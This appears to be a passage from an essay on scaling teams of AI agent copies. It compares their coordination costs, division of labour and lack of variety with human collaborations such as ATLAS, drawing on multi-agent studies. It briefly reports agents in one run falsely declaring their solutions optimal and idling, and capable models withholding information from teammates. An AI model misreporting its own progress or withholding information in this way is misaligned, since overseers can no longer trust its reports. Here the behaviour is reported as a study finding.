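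Zarov and colleagues advise caution about these differences because they are small. The nine-agent teams' scores stayed close to the single agent's throughout. Reaching the same score at the same time with nine times as many workers implies a λ of about zero over this range. The same model in teams of the same size therefore has a λ near 0.5 on one collection of tasks and near zero on another. Scores were below 20 per cent, so many of the EdgeBench problems may be too hard for this model, and eight more copies with the same weights would have the same limits. On EdgeBench, Zarov and colleagues did not test giving the extra computing to one agent or to several separate agents, so they cannot say whether either would have worked better than a team.

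### How output and coordination grew

In the longer training tasks, Zarov and colleagues also counted the lines of code that teams wrote. The count rose with the number of specialists (N) as N^0.41, so doubling the specialists added about a third more code. The exponent was 0.66 in open-ended tasks, which allow many different strategies, and 0.31 in tasks with a single answer or a fixed specification. The gap makes sense, since a team rebuilding an existing program needs a certain amount of code however many members it has. Lines of code are a crude measure of progress, since a good change can shorten a program.

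N leaves out the chief executive, which makes the exponents look lower than they are. Suppose every agent, including the chief executive, wrote the same amount of code. Going from one specialist to eight would take the team from two agents to nine and multiply its output by 4.5. But N would grow eightfold, so the exponent would appear to be about 0.73 instead of 1. A rough correction that counts the chief executive as an equal worker raises 0.41 to about 0.57, the open-ended figure to about 0.91 and the fixed one to about 0.43. The chief executive spends some of its time waiting for others, so the right values probably lie between the corrected and uncorrected ones.

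For human programmers, the work of Scholtes and colleagues implies that the total amount of code changed in a project grew roughly as team size to the power 0.64, close to the agents' uncorrected figure for open-ended tasks. The match may well be a coincidence, since the human projects were much larger. Going from one specialist to eight takes only three doublings, and reaching a million would take another seventeen. Zarov and colleagues acknowledge that this kind of analysis normally needs groups that differ in size by several orders of magnitude.

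They also measured coordination, as the share of working time that agents spent on actions directed at one another or at the shared organisation. It rose from 12 per cent with one specialist to 30 per cent with eight. They compared this with two simple models. Let n be the number of agents, including the chief executive, and let c be the share of an agent's time that one line of communication takes. If every agent talks to every other, each has n − 1 lines to keep up, so the share is

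c × (n − 1).

If agents communicate only up and down a reporting tree, there are n − 1 lines in the whole team, each of which occupies two agents, so the average share is

2c × (n − 1) / n,

which never reaches 2c however large the team gets. With two agents both formulas give c, so the 12 per cent can serve as an estimate of it. For nine agents, the first formula then predicts that they would spend 96 per cent of their time on coordination, and the second predicts 21 per cent. The measured 30 per cent is much closer to the tree. When Zarov and colleagues fitted both models to all the team sizes, the tree again matched well and the fully connected model did not.

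Coordination explains only part of the shortfall in output. Two agents that each spend 88 per cent of their time on the task do the work of 1.76 full-time agents, and nine that each spend 70 per cent do the work of 6.3, or 3.6 times as much. Code output grew only about 2.3-fold between the two team sizes. The rest of the gap could come from duplicated work, from agents waiting for one another, or from tasks that did not need more code. Teams that spent either very little or a great deal of their time coordinating scored below average. The best share was 5 to 15 per cent for small teams and 15 to 20 per cent for large ones, so the nine-agent teams, at 30 per cent, were probably coordinating too much.

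### Leaders and reviewers

Over the training run, the teams changed how they organised themselves. In software-building tasks, lead engineers rose from about 1 per cent of the specialists that chief executives hired early on to 11 per cent by the end. These leads worked on the product themselves rather than acting as managers who collect reports and pass them upwards. They made twice as many changes to the product as other specialists and spent 6.5 per cent of their actions on coordination, against 31 per cent for the rest. Other specialists looked at the lead's record of work 15 times as often as at a colleague's, and the chief executive relied on it to follow the team's progress.

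Over training, opening plans changed in the same direction, towards writing less of the code in parallel. The share that split the program into components for different agents to write fell from 71 to 36 per cent. The share in which one agent owns the main code while others test and review it rose from 22 to 49 per cent. Zarov and colleagues compare this second arrangement to the "surgical team" in 1970s software engineering literature, in which one programmer does the central work and the others support it.

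Agents put much of their effort into checking work. The share of teams in which one agent assessed another's work and gave a verdict rose from 40 to 67 per cent, and the share of hires with a reviewing role doubled from 13 to 26 per cent. The number of tokens agents used on reviews rose from 900 to 2,900 per hour of team activity. Similar changes appeared on tests that the model had not trained on.

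It is unclear how much of this organisation the agents discovered. The experimenters supplied the chief executive, the hiring system and the message board, and the model had learned from human writing about how companies work. Zarov and colleagues have not established how much the leads or the reviews contributed to the scores. They also lacked the computing power to train the same model only as a single agent, and they are unsure whether their training method would work for teams of hundreds.

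The table sets out which runs had a comparison that could show the effect of adding agents.

| Run | Agents | Task | Measure | Result | Control |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, Navier–Stokes | About 10,000 in the successful group | One mathematical problem | Whether and when the group found a proof | Proof 88 hours after the effort began | None |
| OpenAI, Euler | Nearly 100 | One related problem | Whether and when the group found a proof | Proof after about 50 hours | None |
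| Hugging Face and Google | More than 100, with many owners | Making a model run faster | Tokens per second | From about 100 to 492, or 315 without loss of quality | None |
| Claude Opus 5.5 teams | 1 to 100 | 24-hour tasks | Score | Rose with diminishing returns | Teams of other sizes |
| Zarov and colleagues, mixed tests | 9 | 12 sets of test tasks | Score and time taken | Similar scores in a third of the time | One agent with equal tokens; eight separate agents |
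| Zarov and colleagues, EdgeBench | Up to 1, 3, 5 and 9 | 49 open-ended problems, 12 hours each | Best score | 18.5, 19.2, 19.8 and 18.1 per cent | One agent, without equal tokens |
| Zarov and colleagues, long training tasks | 1 to 8 specialists and a chief executive | Mostly building software | Lines of code | Grew as N^0.41 | Teams of other sizes |

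## Which coordination costs would copies of one AI avoid?

The nine-agent Avalon-M1 teams spent 30 per cent of their working time on coordination, which covers several kinds of work. A large research group has to train newcomers, build enough trust to agree on decisions, pass information around, stop members from duplicating one another's work, and combine the results. Copies of one AI would save the most time on training and reaching agreement. They would have less of an advantage in the other tasks, because a copy, like a person, knows only what it has learned or read, and can read only a limited amount.

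### Training newcomers

Fred Brooks managed the development of IBM's OS/360 operating system in the 1960s. In *The Mythical Man-Month* (1975) he proposed what became known as Brooks's law: "Adding manpower to a late software project makes it later." He admitted that this was an oversimplification, but argued that adding people causes delays because somebody has to divide up the work again, newcomers take up the time of the people who train them, and a larger team has more people to keep informed.

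Suppose five programmers have 30 person-weeks of work left, which would take them six weeks. Their manager adds three people, who each need five weeks to learn the project and take up half of an experienced colleague's time while they do. In those five weeks, the original five complete 17.5 person-weeks of work instead of 25. The team of eight then needs about 1.6 weeks to finish the remaining 12.5, so the project takes about 6.6 weeks instead of six. A physics collaboration constantly loses time this way, because its experienced members have to supervise doctoral students while also running the experiment.

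A new copy of an AI model already has every skill the other copies have. It only needs to learn about the project, which it can do by reading a file, without taking up anyone's time. At the prices for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 quoted in *Stateless Language Agents* (Zhang, Ji and colleagues, 2026), reading a briefing of 100,000 tokens, about the length of a short novel, costs 50 cents for one copy and $500 for a thousand.

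However, a physicist learns how the detector works once and uses the knowledge for years, whereas a copy needs the briefing again each time it starts with an empty context. Zhang and colleagues built their research system around this limit. Their agents keep no conversation from one session to the next, so ordinary software stores the solutions and test results so far and writes a new briefing for each session. In one run of a billion tokens, the agents wrote only 1.3 per cent of the tokens and read the rest, much of it many times over. Providers charge a tenth of the normal price for text that their servers have recently processed, but at the quoted prices reading still made up about two thirds of the cost. Some of that reading was part of the research rather than briefing, such as studying code and test results. Briefing each new copy therefore costs very little, but the cost recurs in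 every session.

### Trust and agreement

Large physics experiments often have to choose between rival detector technologies. According to Hoecker, small groups meet at workshops, run simulations, and build prototypes to test in particle beams. When a collaboration submits its letter of intent, it has usually settled the main directions of the design but not every technology. It makes the final choices in a technical design report, a step he warns "may be painful". ATLAS submitted a technical proposal two years after its letter of intent, and its design reports followed.

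Suppose two groups of institutes have each put 50 person-years into a sensor for the same part of the detector, and the collaboration chooses one. The losing group has expertise that the experiment no longer needs, students whose projects have ended, and a funding agency that paid for the rejected sensor. The collaboration still needs that group to stay and help build the other design.

An AI laboratory could stop work on the losing design in seconds and give its copies the winning group's notes. OpenAI's researchers did something similar when they moved agents from other Millennium problems to Navier–Stokes. Copies would avoid the negotiation, but that is only part of what makes the choice slow for physicists. They also have to build and test prototypes to find out which sensor is better, and copies would need the same evidence.

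Some disagreements arise because collaborators work for different institutions. *Collaborative Dynamics of Distributed Science Teams* (Cummings, 2010) lists several ways universities differ, including the journals they value, their customs about authorship, and whether they promote people for work across disciplines. Copies that belong to a single laboratory have no such differences to settle.

Copies may not always help one another, though. *More Capable, Less Cooperative?* (Yadav, Black and Sourbut, 2026) tested eight models in a simple game where agents lost nothing by sharing information and were told to maximise the group's revenue. OpenAI's o3 reached 17 per cent of the best possible group result, while the weaker o3-mini reached 50 per cent. Yadav and colleagues then automated one side of the agents' communication to separate models that could not use information well from models that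 did not share it. Several capable models withheld information although they gained nothing by it. A small reward for sharing largely solved that problem, and an explicit communication procedure roughly doubled the performance of models that could not use information well.

These were 2025 models in an artificial game, and a developer can train agents to cooperate, as Zarov and colleagues did by giving the whole team one score. The result still means that someone has to do this training and check that it worked. A company can do it once for all its copies, whereas a collaboration has to earn the trust of each new member.

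Copies can also settle on a wrong answer without arguing. Zhang and colleagues describe a run of CORAL, a rival research system, on a program for graphics chips. The last improvement came after 231 million tokens, but the run continued until it had used its full billion. The agents kept declaring their solutions optimal, and 98 per cent of the final 1,500 sessions ran no commands. Restarting the agents did not help, because each one resumed the conversation in which it had decided to stop.

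### Communicating

In a full mesh, where every member of a group communicates with every other member, n people have n(n − 1)/2 channels. Nine people have 36 channels, and 3,000 people, about the number of scientific authors in ATLAS, have about 4.5 million.

Zarov and colleagues compared two models of how a group of n workers communicates. In a mesh, each worker spends c(n − 1) of their time communicating, where c is the share of time that one channel takes. In a reporting tree, the average is 2c(n − 1)/n. The table applies both models to larger groups, with c = 5 per cent, or two hours of a 40-hour week per channel.

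| Workers | Channels in a full mesh | Time spent communicating, mesh | Average time spent communicating, tree |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 5% | 5% |
| 9 | 36 | 40% | 8.9% |
| 21 | 210 | 100% | 9.5% |
| 3,000 | 4,498,500 | 150 times the time available | 10.0% |

If each of the n members of a mesh spends a fraction c of their time coordinating with each other member, the group has the equivalent of n × (1 − c(n − 1)) full-time workers left for real work. At c = 5 per cent, this reaches a maximum of 5.5 when the group has 10 or 11 members. Adding a twelfth member reduces the group's total output, as Brooks's law predicts, even if that person needs no training. At 21 members, nobody has any time left for real work.

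In a tree, by contrast, the time left for work is n − 2c(n − 1), so each extra worker adds 0.9 of a full-time worker however large the group is, and the headcount exponent is almost exactly 1. If copies could work in a perfect tree, communication would take a fixed 10 per cent of researchers' time during a takeoff, which is negligible compared with the other uncertainties in a forecast.

Real trees work less well than the average suggests, because managers spend much more time communicating than workers do. A worker with one superior spends 5 per cent of the week communicating. A manager with a superior and ten reports spends 55 per cent, and one with a superior and 19 reports spends the whole week. If each manager has at most ten reports, a group needs four levels below the top to hold 3,000 members and six to hold a million.

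Each level also loses some detail. If each manager's summary keeps 90 per cent of what matters, a discovery made four levels down reaches the top with 66 per cent of its detail, and one made six levels down with 53 per cent. In a tree of a million agents, a finding sent from one branch to an agent at the bottom of another may have to go six levels up and six down, which would leave 28 per cent of its detail. The organisation can let the two agents communicate directly, but each such link moves it back towards the mesh.

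Evidence from human science suggests that divisions between groups hinder collaboration more than differences in expertise do. Cummings and the psychologist Sara Kiesler studied 62 collaborations that the US National Science Foundation supported in 1998 and 1999 (summary reprinted in NESCent's *Selected Papers on The Science of Science*). Projects whose leaders came from more universities were significantly less well coordinated and reported fewer good outcomes, while those whose leaders came from more disciplines did as well as the others. Bringing distant researchers together in person helped only slightly.

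*Coordination costs and project outcomes in multi-university collaborations* (Cummings and Kiesler, 2007), a larger study of 491 collaborations, found that coordination activities predicted outcomes such as new knowledge, new tools and trained students. Dividing responsibility for tasks and passing knowledge between investigators were the strongest predictors. Both studies were observational, so well-run projects may differ from badly run ones in other ways too.

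Cummings lists several effects of distance on a team, including less informal conversation, less common ground, less awareness of what others are doing, and more delays and misunderstandings. Copies would avoid some of these because they have the same vocabulary and background knowledge and never have to wait for a colleague in another time zone. But copies can't overhear a conversation in the corridor, so in this respect they are like a team whose members work far apart.

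Working faster also doesn't reduce the share of time that copies spend communicating. A copy reads and writes much faster than a person, but it also does the rest of its work much faster. If both speed up equally, c doesn't change, and a full mesh of 21 members still has no time left for other work. The exception is when a copy is waiting for an experiment, because it can then read messages without taking time from other work.

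Shared memory reduces the cost of writing, because an agent writes a result once and any number of others can read it. But at the GPT-5.5 prices, a token of new text costs six times as much to write as to read, so six agents reading a message cost as much as writing it. Large networks therefore have to limit which messages each agent reads. The network of more than a thousand agents in *Scaling Large Language Model-based Multi-Agent Collaboration* (2024) doesn't send every message to every agent, because that would overload the agents' contexts.

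Giving agents more to read can also make them perform worse. In Zhang and colleagues' standard set-up, each worker sees only its own assignment, its best solution so far and the results of its last test. In one long run, workers could also read the full history and every other worker's current solution. Their task was to reduce the number of processor cycles a small program needs, and they finished at 1,336 cycles, against an average of 1,112 over three runs of the standard set-up. This was only one run, but shorter tests also favoured the standard set-up.

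Copies have one clear advantage in a management hierarchy. Xian, Gabison and colleagues (2025) point out in *Reliable agent engineering should integrate machine-compatible organizational principles* that firms become less efficient as they grow partly because they cannot replicate good managers. A laboratory can put a copy of its best model in every management position.

How much this helps is unclear. *Can Small Agents Collaborate to Beat a Single Large Language Model?* (Żywot, Chen and colleagues, 2026) found that a team's performance depended mainly on the coordinating agent's ability, and that a team of small models with a good coordinator could beat a much larger model working alone. But *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) found that the workers' ability mattered more in a test on web searches.

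### Duplicated work and combined results

ATLAS avoids duplicating work mostly by planning, because each funding agency promises particular components in advance. Copies of one AI have no such plan unless somebody makes one, and agents with the same weights that read the same log may well choose the same next step.

Zhang and colleagues saw this in another CORAL run, where the agents were translating a piece of software into low-level code. Two agents started from the same version, added the same feature and got the same score. They then both worked on the next feature, although one had posted a note claiming it. The note would have prevented this overlap if the other agent had read it and acted on it.

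In Zhang and colleagues' own system, an agent called the Advisor reads a summary of all the results and gives each worker a specific experiment. To measure the effect of these assignments, the team saved the state of a run, restarted it with and without them, and let each version use another 100 million tokens. Without assignments, progress on the cycle-reduction task was 10 per cent lower from one starting point and 46 per cent lower from another. On the translation task it was 53 and 84 per cent lower. Duplicated work slows copies just as it slows people, but a central plan is easier to impose on copies and can change every few minutes.

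The type of task matters most when combining results. The parts of a detector have to fit together physically, so ATLAS needs a project office to coordinate schedules, costs and risks across all its systems. Zhang and colleagues' system avoids most of this coordination. An automatic test scores every solution and the software keeps the best one, but most research questions have no such test.

Without a test, agents have to read one another's work and reconcile it. Kim and colleagues tried one arrangement in which several agents worked separately and software joined their answers. These teams succeeded on 37 per cent of tasks, against 47 per cent for a single agent. Teams that used a coordinator or a debate to combine the answers roughly matched the single agent. Kim and colleagues also report that the separate agents multiplied errors 17-fold, but that figure is an estimate of the extra computation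 that coordination failures cause. The separate agents' failure rate was only about 1.2 times the single agent's.

### What agent teams have spent on coordination

Kim and colleagues ran the broadest controlled test of these costs, comparing 260 configurations across nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic and six sets of tasks. Every team had the same total computing budget as a single agent. Depending on the team, the agents worked separately, reported to a coordinator, debated with one another, or both reported to a coordinator and debated.

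On average, teams did 0.3 per cent worse than single agents, but results varied widely. On financial analysis, teams with a coordinator succeeded on 63 per cent of tasks, against 35 per cent for a single agent. The work divided naturally, so one agent could read regulatory news while another read company filings. On planning tasks from the game Minecraft, every kind of team did worse than a single agent, by 39 to 70 per cent. A single agent could make a wall in three steps, by looking up the recipe, moving the stone into place and crafting it. A team assigned one agent to look up the recipe and another to check the inventory, which every agent could already see.

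Coordination also took up a lot of the teams' effort. A single agent needed about 7 turns per task (a turn is one round of reasoning and response), a team with a coordinator 28, and a team with both a coordinator and debate 44. Kim and colleagues fit the growth in turns with the formula

turns = 2.72 × (n + 0.5)^1.724.

Total communication grows roughly in proportion to n in a tree and to n² in a mesh, so an exponent of 1.724 is closer to the mesh. But the formula describes averages over a few very small teams, and among teams of three the number of turns ranged from 11 to 26 depending on the arrangement. It should not be extrapolated to thousands of agents.

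The most important finding for forecasts is that teams help less as the single agent gets stronger. Kim and colleagues found that extra agents tended to make results worse once a single agent's success rate exceeded about 45 per cent. The later version of their paper, in *Nature Machine Intelligence*, is titled *Capable language models can outgrow the benefits of collaboration* (2026). If this pattern holds for AI research, the highly capable copies in takeoff forecasts might gain little from working together.

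The statistical support for it is weaker than the title suggests. The interaction between a single agent's success rate and the number of agents is highly significant in the basic analysis (p = 0.004). Kim and colleagues describe it only as suggestive after correcting for the number of hypotheses they tested, and it loses significance when they account for all the configurations coming from only six sets of tasks. The effect of the single agent's success rate by itself does survive both corrections. That effect is positive, and it mostly means that tasks that are easy for one agent are also easy for a team.

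Other evidence points in the same direction, though. In two of the six sets of tasks, the 45 per cent threshold correctly distinguished cases where teams helped from cases where they didn't 94 per cent of the time, in a sample of 16. *MECoBench* (2026), which tests agents in simulated physical environments, found that most models gained from a second agent, and that weak and mid-level models gained most.

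The pattern probably arises partly because an agent that already succeeds on 90 per cent of tasks cannot improve by much, however good its colleagues are. The fixed token budget also puts teams at a disadvantage. Each trial used about 4,800 tokens on average, so each member of a team of three had about 1,600 in which to read the task, talk and work. A research project can use a million times as much, which leaves far more room for work between messages. Kim and colleagues measured success, not speed, so their results do not show whether a team would have finished sooner.

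Wu, Liang and Hu (2026), in *When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems*, tested larger teams, with 1 to 32 agents building web applications such as an online shop. Tokens per agent fell as teams grew to about eight agents, then rose. They call eight the efficient size, but total tokens rose with every increase in team size, so a single agent always used the fewest. Tokens per agent can fall even when the total rises, because more agents share the work. The rise after eight agents is more informative, because it means the total was growing faster than the number of agents.

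Wu, Liang and Hu did not measure the quality of the applications in this test, and they say they could not separate the cost of coordination from the cost of the work.

They then organised agents as Brooks had recommended for human programmers, with specialists around a central coordinator. On five applications, this team completed 86 per cent of the required features on average. They also ran Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, which completed 82 per cent with about the same number of tokens. The team took 34 per cent longer than Claude Code, but most of the difference came from one application.

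The best evidence that copies can coordinate with almost no overhead comes from Zhang and colleagues. Their coordinating agent, the Advisor, used 0.24 per cent of all tokens on the cycle-reduction task and 0.51 per cent on the translation task. The coordinating agent in a rival system, SwarmResearch, used 8.4 and 10.7 per cent. The difference arises largely because SwarmResearch's coordinator keeps one long conversation. On the cycle-reduction task it read about 99,000 tokens each time it acted, while a fresh session starts with about 8,000. Zhang and colleagues' system also found better solutions than SwarmResearch.

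But the Advisor's share leaves out the time that workers lose when they wait, repeat one another's work or follow a poor assignment. Those losses reduce how much faster a larger team finishes. Zhang and colleagues ran the same tasks with 1, 3, 7 and 15 workers and the same total number of tokens.

| Workers | Cycle reduction: cycles (lower is better) | Cycle reduction: hours | Dart to Haskell: score | Git to Zig: score | Translation to low-level code: score | Lua compiler: score | Average hours, last four tasks |
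|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,109 | 98.1 | 14.8 | 25.7 | 27.1 | 97.3 | 62.1 |
| 3 | 1,112 | 39.0 | 45.2 | 28.8 | 31.3 | 96.2 | 22.6 |
| 7 | 1,113 | 18.3 | 18.1 | 29.0 | 34.5 | 96.2 | 14.4 |
| 15 | 1,107 | 14.8 | 38.1 | 24.8 | 31.9 | 89.6 | 8.5 |

On cycle reduction, every team size reached almost the same result, so the times are comparable. Fifteen workers finished 6.6 times as fast as one, which corresponds to λ = 0.7. Going from one worker to seven made the run 5.4 times as fast (λ = 0.87), but going from seven to fifteen made it only 1.24 times as fast (λ = 0.28). On the four software tasks, the average time kept falling as workers were added, but fifteen workers never got the best score. The scores also vary erratically, as in the Dart column, probably because of luck, since most of these figures come from single runs.

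Coordination still slows a team of fifteen that works 6.6 times as fast as one agent, even if its coordinator uses almost no tokens. The arrangement may also stop working as teams grow. With three workers, the Advisor accounted for 1.2 to 2.3 per cent of the cost, and each worker for about 33 per cent. If the Advisor's load grew in proportion to the number of workers, it would be as busy as a worker once the team had about 40 to 80 workers. This estimate uses cost as a rough measure of time, and a better summary of the results could let the Advisor handle more workers. Zhang and colleagues suggest splitting the job among several Advisors that each see part of the results, but those Advisors would then have to keep one another informed.

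## Can identical copies divide up the work and explore different ideas?

A group can divide its labour by giving each member the part of a task that suits their skills, or by having members try rival approaches to a problem nobody yet knows how to solve. Copies of one AI gain little from dividing work by skill, because they all have the same skills. They are also worse than people at trying rival approaches, because copies with the same weights tend to prefer the same one.

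### Dividing work by skill

Physicists at the Large Hadron Collider have to know how each part of a detector can produce misleading data. Nautilus' *Who Really Found the Higgs Boson* lists six parts, including a pixel detector, a muon system and two kinds of calorimeter, which measure energy. A change to the electronic settings of any of them can hide a real signal or produce a false one, and the detector itself changes as it ages. Nautilus reports that roughly 100 physicists worked on analyzing a single, fairly straightforward decay of the Higgs boson. A member of ATLAS told CERN Courier that people there mostly work in small groups because the detector has so many subsystems.

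The economist Benjamin Jones (not Charles Jones, whose growth model includes λ) sees this as part of a general trend. In *The Burden of Knowledge and the ‘Death of the Renaissance Man’*, Jones (2008) argues that as knowledge accumulates, each generation has more to learn before it can add anything. Innovators respond by studying for longer and mastering a narrower field, which makes them less able to innovate alone and more reliant on teams. In an earlier version, Jones (2005) tested six predictions of this theory on data about individual inventors and found evidence consistent with all six.

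*Against the Burden of Knowledge* objects that a new theory can make old knowledge unnecessary. Astronomers who replaced Copernicus's circular orbits with ellipses did not need to master the elaborate Earth-centred system that Copernicus had displaced. This objection is weaker at ATLAS, where physicists have to understand the detector whichever theory they are testing.

Copies avoid most of the burden of knowledge because a company has to educate the model only once. If the model is good enough, one copy can work out how a calorimeter fault would affect a statistical test, which at ATLAS might take two specialists and a meeting. Jones argues that his theory can also explain the much-debated trends toward less productivity growth and fewer patents per unit of research effort. If he is right, part of the historical slowdown comes from having to educate each person, and a forecaster who estimates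 φ from human data will overestimate how hard it is for copies to find ideas.

Copies still have a reason to specialise, because their training doesn't include the current state of a particular project. Suppose a project's code, notes and test results come to five million tokens, and a copy can hold one million in its context. Five copies can then each read a fifth. This is specialisation by context, and the role descriptions that Avalon-M1's chief executive wrote are a simple version of it. A laboratory can set it up in seconds and turn one specialist into another by giving it different files, but the copy has to reread those files in every session. A copy probably learns very little from a title such as "Data Engineer", which mostly assigns it one part of the work and keeps it off the rest.

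A laboratory can also specialise copies by fine-tuning, which means training the finished model further on a narrower set of examples. It then runs the result alongside the original. The new skill takes up no context and lasts from one session to the next. However, the training uses computing power, and the laboratory may have to repeat it each time it moves to a new model. Fine-tuning can also weaken a model in other areas, so the laboratory might no longer be able to move its specialists freely between jobs.

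### Spreading effort over rival ideas

Skills matter less when the difficulty is that nobody knows which approach will work. In *The Communication Structure of Epistemic Communities* (2007), the philosopher Kevin Zollman used a simple model from the economists Venkatesh Bala and Sanjeev Goyal to study how much researchers in that position should tell one another.

In Zollman's example, four medical researchers have an old treatment that they understand well and a new one that may be better or worse. Each assigns a probability to the new treatment being better and works on whichever treatment they think is superior. Only work on the new treatment produces evidence about which is better. The researchers then revise their beliefs by Bayes' rule, which multiplies the odds of a claim by how many times more probable the evidence is if the claim is true than if it is false.

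Researchers C and D initially favour the new treatment and test it. The treatment is better, but by bad luck each gets a slightly unfavourable result, which has a probability of 0.4 if the treatment is better and 0.6 if it is worse. Each result therefore multiplies the odds that the treatment is better by two thirds. The table shows what all four researchers believe if they see only their own results, and if they share them.

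| Researcher | Starting belief | After own results only | After sharing both results |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.18 |
| B | 0.49 | 0.49 | 0.30 |
| C | 0.51 | 0.41 | 0.32 |
| D | 0.66 | 0.56 | 0.46 |

D starts with odds of 0.66 to 0.34, or 1.94. Her own result lowers them to 1.29, a belief of 0.56. If she saw only that result, she would test the new treatment again and might discover the mistake. C's result lowers the odds further to 0.86, a belief of 0.46, and she gives up as well. Nobody is then testing the new treatment, so no new evidence can change anyone's mind. The chance of two unfavourable results is 0.4 × 0.4, or 16 per cent.

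Zollman then simulated larger groups, 10,000 times for each arrangement. Researchers in a ring, where each saw only the results of two neighbours, settled on the better treatment more often than researchers who saw everything. A ring in which everyone could also see one member's results came in between. But the fully connected groups settled much faster. When Zollman compared every possible network of six researchers, the networks with fewer links were generally more reliable. After disappointing results, about four times as many researchers changed treatment in a fully connected group of six as in the most reliable network.

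Bad luck and good evidence both spread quickly in a connected group. Rosenstock, O’Connor and Bruner (2016), in *In Epistemic Networks, Is Less Really More?*, found that the harm from spreading bad luck outweighs the benefit of spreading good evidence only in a narrow range of conditions. Zollman had set the treatments' success rates at 50 and 50.1 per cent. In groups of six, the ring's advantage was only about two percentage points when the better treatment worked 51 per cent of the time, and effectively zero at 53 per cent. It also shrank when each researcher ran more trials per round or the group was large. With 100 researchers and Zollman's original success rates, the fully connected group found the better treatment in 99.12 per cent of runs and the ring in all of them. The ring took 1,977 rounds on average and the connected group took 20, a hundredfold delay that few organisations would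 accept to remove an error rate of less than one per cent.

Some changes to the model reverse the result. Rosenstock and colleagues cite earlier work by Kummerfeld and Zollman, in which researchers sometimes try the option they think is worse. If they do this often enough, full communication works better than a ring. Across versions of the model, a group benefits if some members keep testing rival options for a while.

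Zollman's review of the field, *Beliefs and Social Networks* (2025), now says that this variety matters for difficult problems but has little value for easy ones. It also covers experiments in which people searched for solutions to puzzles, and in some of them limiting what participants could see improved the group's result. Groups can keep their variety in other ways, such as having members start with extreme beliefs that are hard to shift. But *The Epistemic Benefit of Transient Diversity* (Zollman, 2009) found that a group which combines extreme beliefs with limited information may never agree.

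### What happens if every researcher starts with the same belief

A collective with a full shared memory resembles the fully connected group, except that the copies start from nearly the same belief and Zollman's researchers do not. His group tested the new treatment only because its members disagreed. Four copies that all started with the group's average belief, 0.4975, would all choose the old treatment and never test the new one.

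More copies wouldn't help. If a thousand copies all started at 0.55, they would all test the new treatment, and with so many results they would almost certainly find that it was better. If they all started at 0.49, none would test it. A large collective is therefore well protected against unlucky experiments, but not against neglecting a good idea that every copy thinks is slightly unpromising. In practice, chance differences between copies might lead a few to try the new treatment anyway, but a laboratory could not count on this if the idea looked clearly bad to the model.

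The laboratory can, however, order some copies to work on the option they think is worse. Among human scientists, competition for credit may push some people toward the less popular approach, because they have fewer rivals there. In the Navier–Stokes run, OpenAI gave opposite statements of the problem to separate groups and passed useful insights between them only later. This suits collectives well, because they keep the speed of shared results without all working on the same approach. But somebody still has to list the options, and if a copy does it, its habits of thought may determine which ones are left out.

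### How alike are the ideas of language models?

Trammell considers this lack of variety a severe limitation of today's models. He argues that even if every copy of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 were as clever as Einstein, their biases would be highly correlated. Einstein and Niels Bohr argued for years about whether quantum mechanics was a complete theory, and one Einstein working alongside one Bohr might have made faster progress on it than a hundred Einsteins.

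In *Artificial Hivemind* (2025), Jiang and colleagues asked 25 language models for a metaphor about time, 50 times each. They reported that the answers formed two main clusters, one comparing time to a river and the other to a weaver, and that models from different companies often gave strikingly similar answers to open-ended questions.

Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, repeated the exercise with 15 models and used another model to label the comparison in each of the 750 answers. The river appeared in 80.5 per cent of them. A sculptor (18.4 per cent) and a pickpocket (16.4 per cent) were both more common than the weaver (13.6 per cent), and there were many rarer comparisons. In the answers that Jiang's team had collected from 43 models, the river appeared in 90.2 per cent. Schaeffer and colleagues therefore reject the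 description of two clusters but agree that one idea dominates.

According to their labels, the 617 answers that gave a single metaphor used only 11 different comparisons. Another 132 answers offered a choice of several metaphors, including 26 comparisons that appeared in none of the 617. The models could produce other ideas, but rarely chose them when they gave only one. So instead of asking a thousand copies for their best idea, a collective might get more variety by asking one copy for a long list and giving each item to a different copy. The two sets of answers aren't fully comparable, though, because most of the answers with several metaphors came from five of the 15 models.

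*Artificial Hivemind* also relied on similarity scores, which are harder to interpret. A program converts each answer into a list of numbers and compares the lists, and a score close to 1 means two answers have nearly the same meaning. Jiang and colleagues treated a score above 0.8 as a sign that answers had converged. Schaeffer and colleagues found that 20 to 32 per cent of pairs of answers to the same question passed 0.8 even when they expressed different ideas. Pairs in the original study passed 0.8 two to three times as often, so some of the similarity remains unexplained. Neither team measured how similar people's answers to the same questions would be. Schaeffer and colleagues also found that changing the prompt reliably made the answers more varied.

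*AI and Its Impact on Creativity and Diversity* (2026), a study of new product ideas, did include people. It scored variety as one minus the average similarity between ideas. No single model came close to the human score, but a pool of 100 ideas, 25 each from models by OpenAI, Google, DeepSeek and Anthropic, almost reached it. The four models date from early 2025 or before, and the study offers early evidence that more powerful models may produce more varied ideas.

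That is encouraging for a group that can use everyone's models, as Hugging Face's public collective could, but a company racing its competitors may have only its own. It could train several models separately, but that would take computing power, perhaps from the experiments that the researchers were meant to run. Metaphors and product ideas are also very different from research hypotheses, most of which fail when tested.

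### Sharing solutions can remove variety

*The Interaction Tax* (Ann, Liu and Tan, 2026) used tasks closer to research, namely 11 optimisation problems whose solutions a program can score. It compared single-model teams with teams that mixed Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's GPT-4o and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash. Every single-model team scored zero on at least one problem, while no mixed team did.

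Ann and colleagues then let agents read one another's complete solutions. The average distance between the agents' solutions fell from 0.315 to 0.229, mostly in a single round. In three arrangements of this kind, mixed teams did slightly worse than agents that had worked independently, and single-model teams did slightly better. This would make sense if copies of one model have little variety to lose. If so, a collective of copies may be able to share its work fairly freely, though it would start with fewer ideas than a mixed team.

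The advantage of mixed teams came almost entirely from one mathematical problem, named after Paul Erdős. On that problem GPT-4o scored 0.71 by giving the same trivial answer every time, while Claude and Gemini scored 0.13 and 0.14. When Ann and colleagues removed this problem, the measured benefit of mixing models fell from 0.188 to 0.014, which is too small to distinguish from zero. The case illustrates Trammell's point, since a team of only Claude copies would probably have missed the better answer. It also shows that useful differences between models can be a matter of luck, which a laboratory can't plan for.

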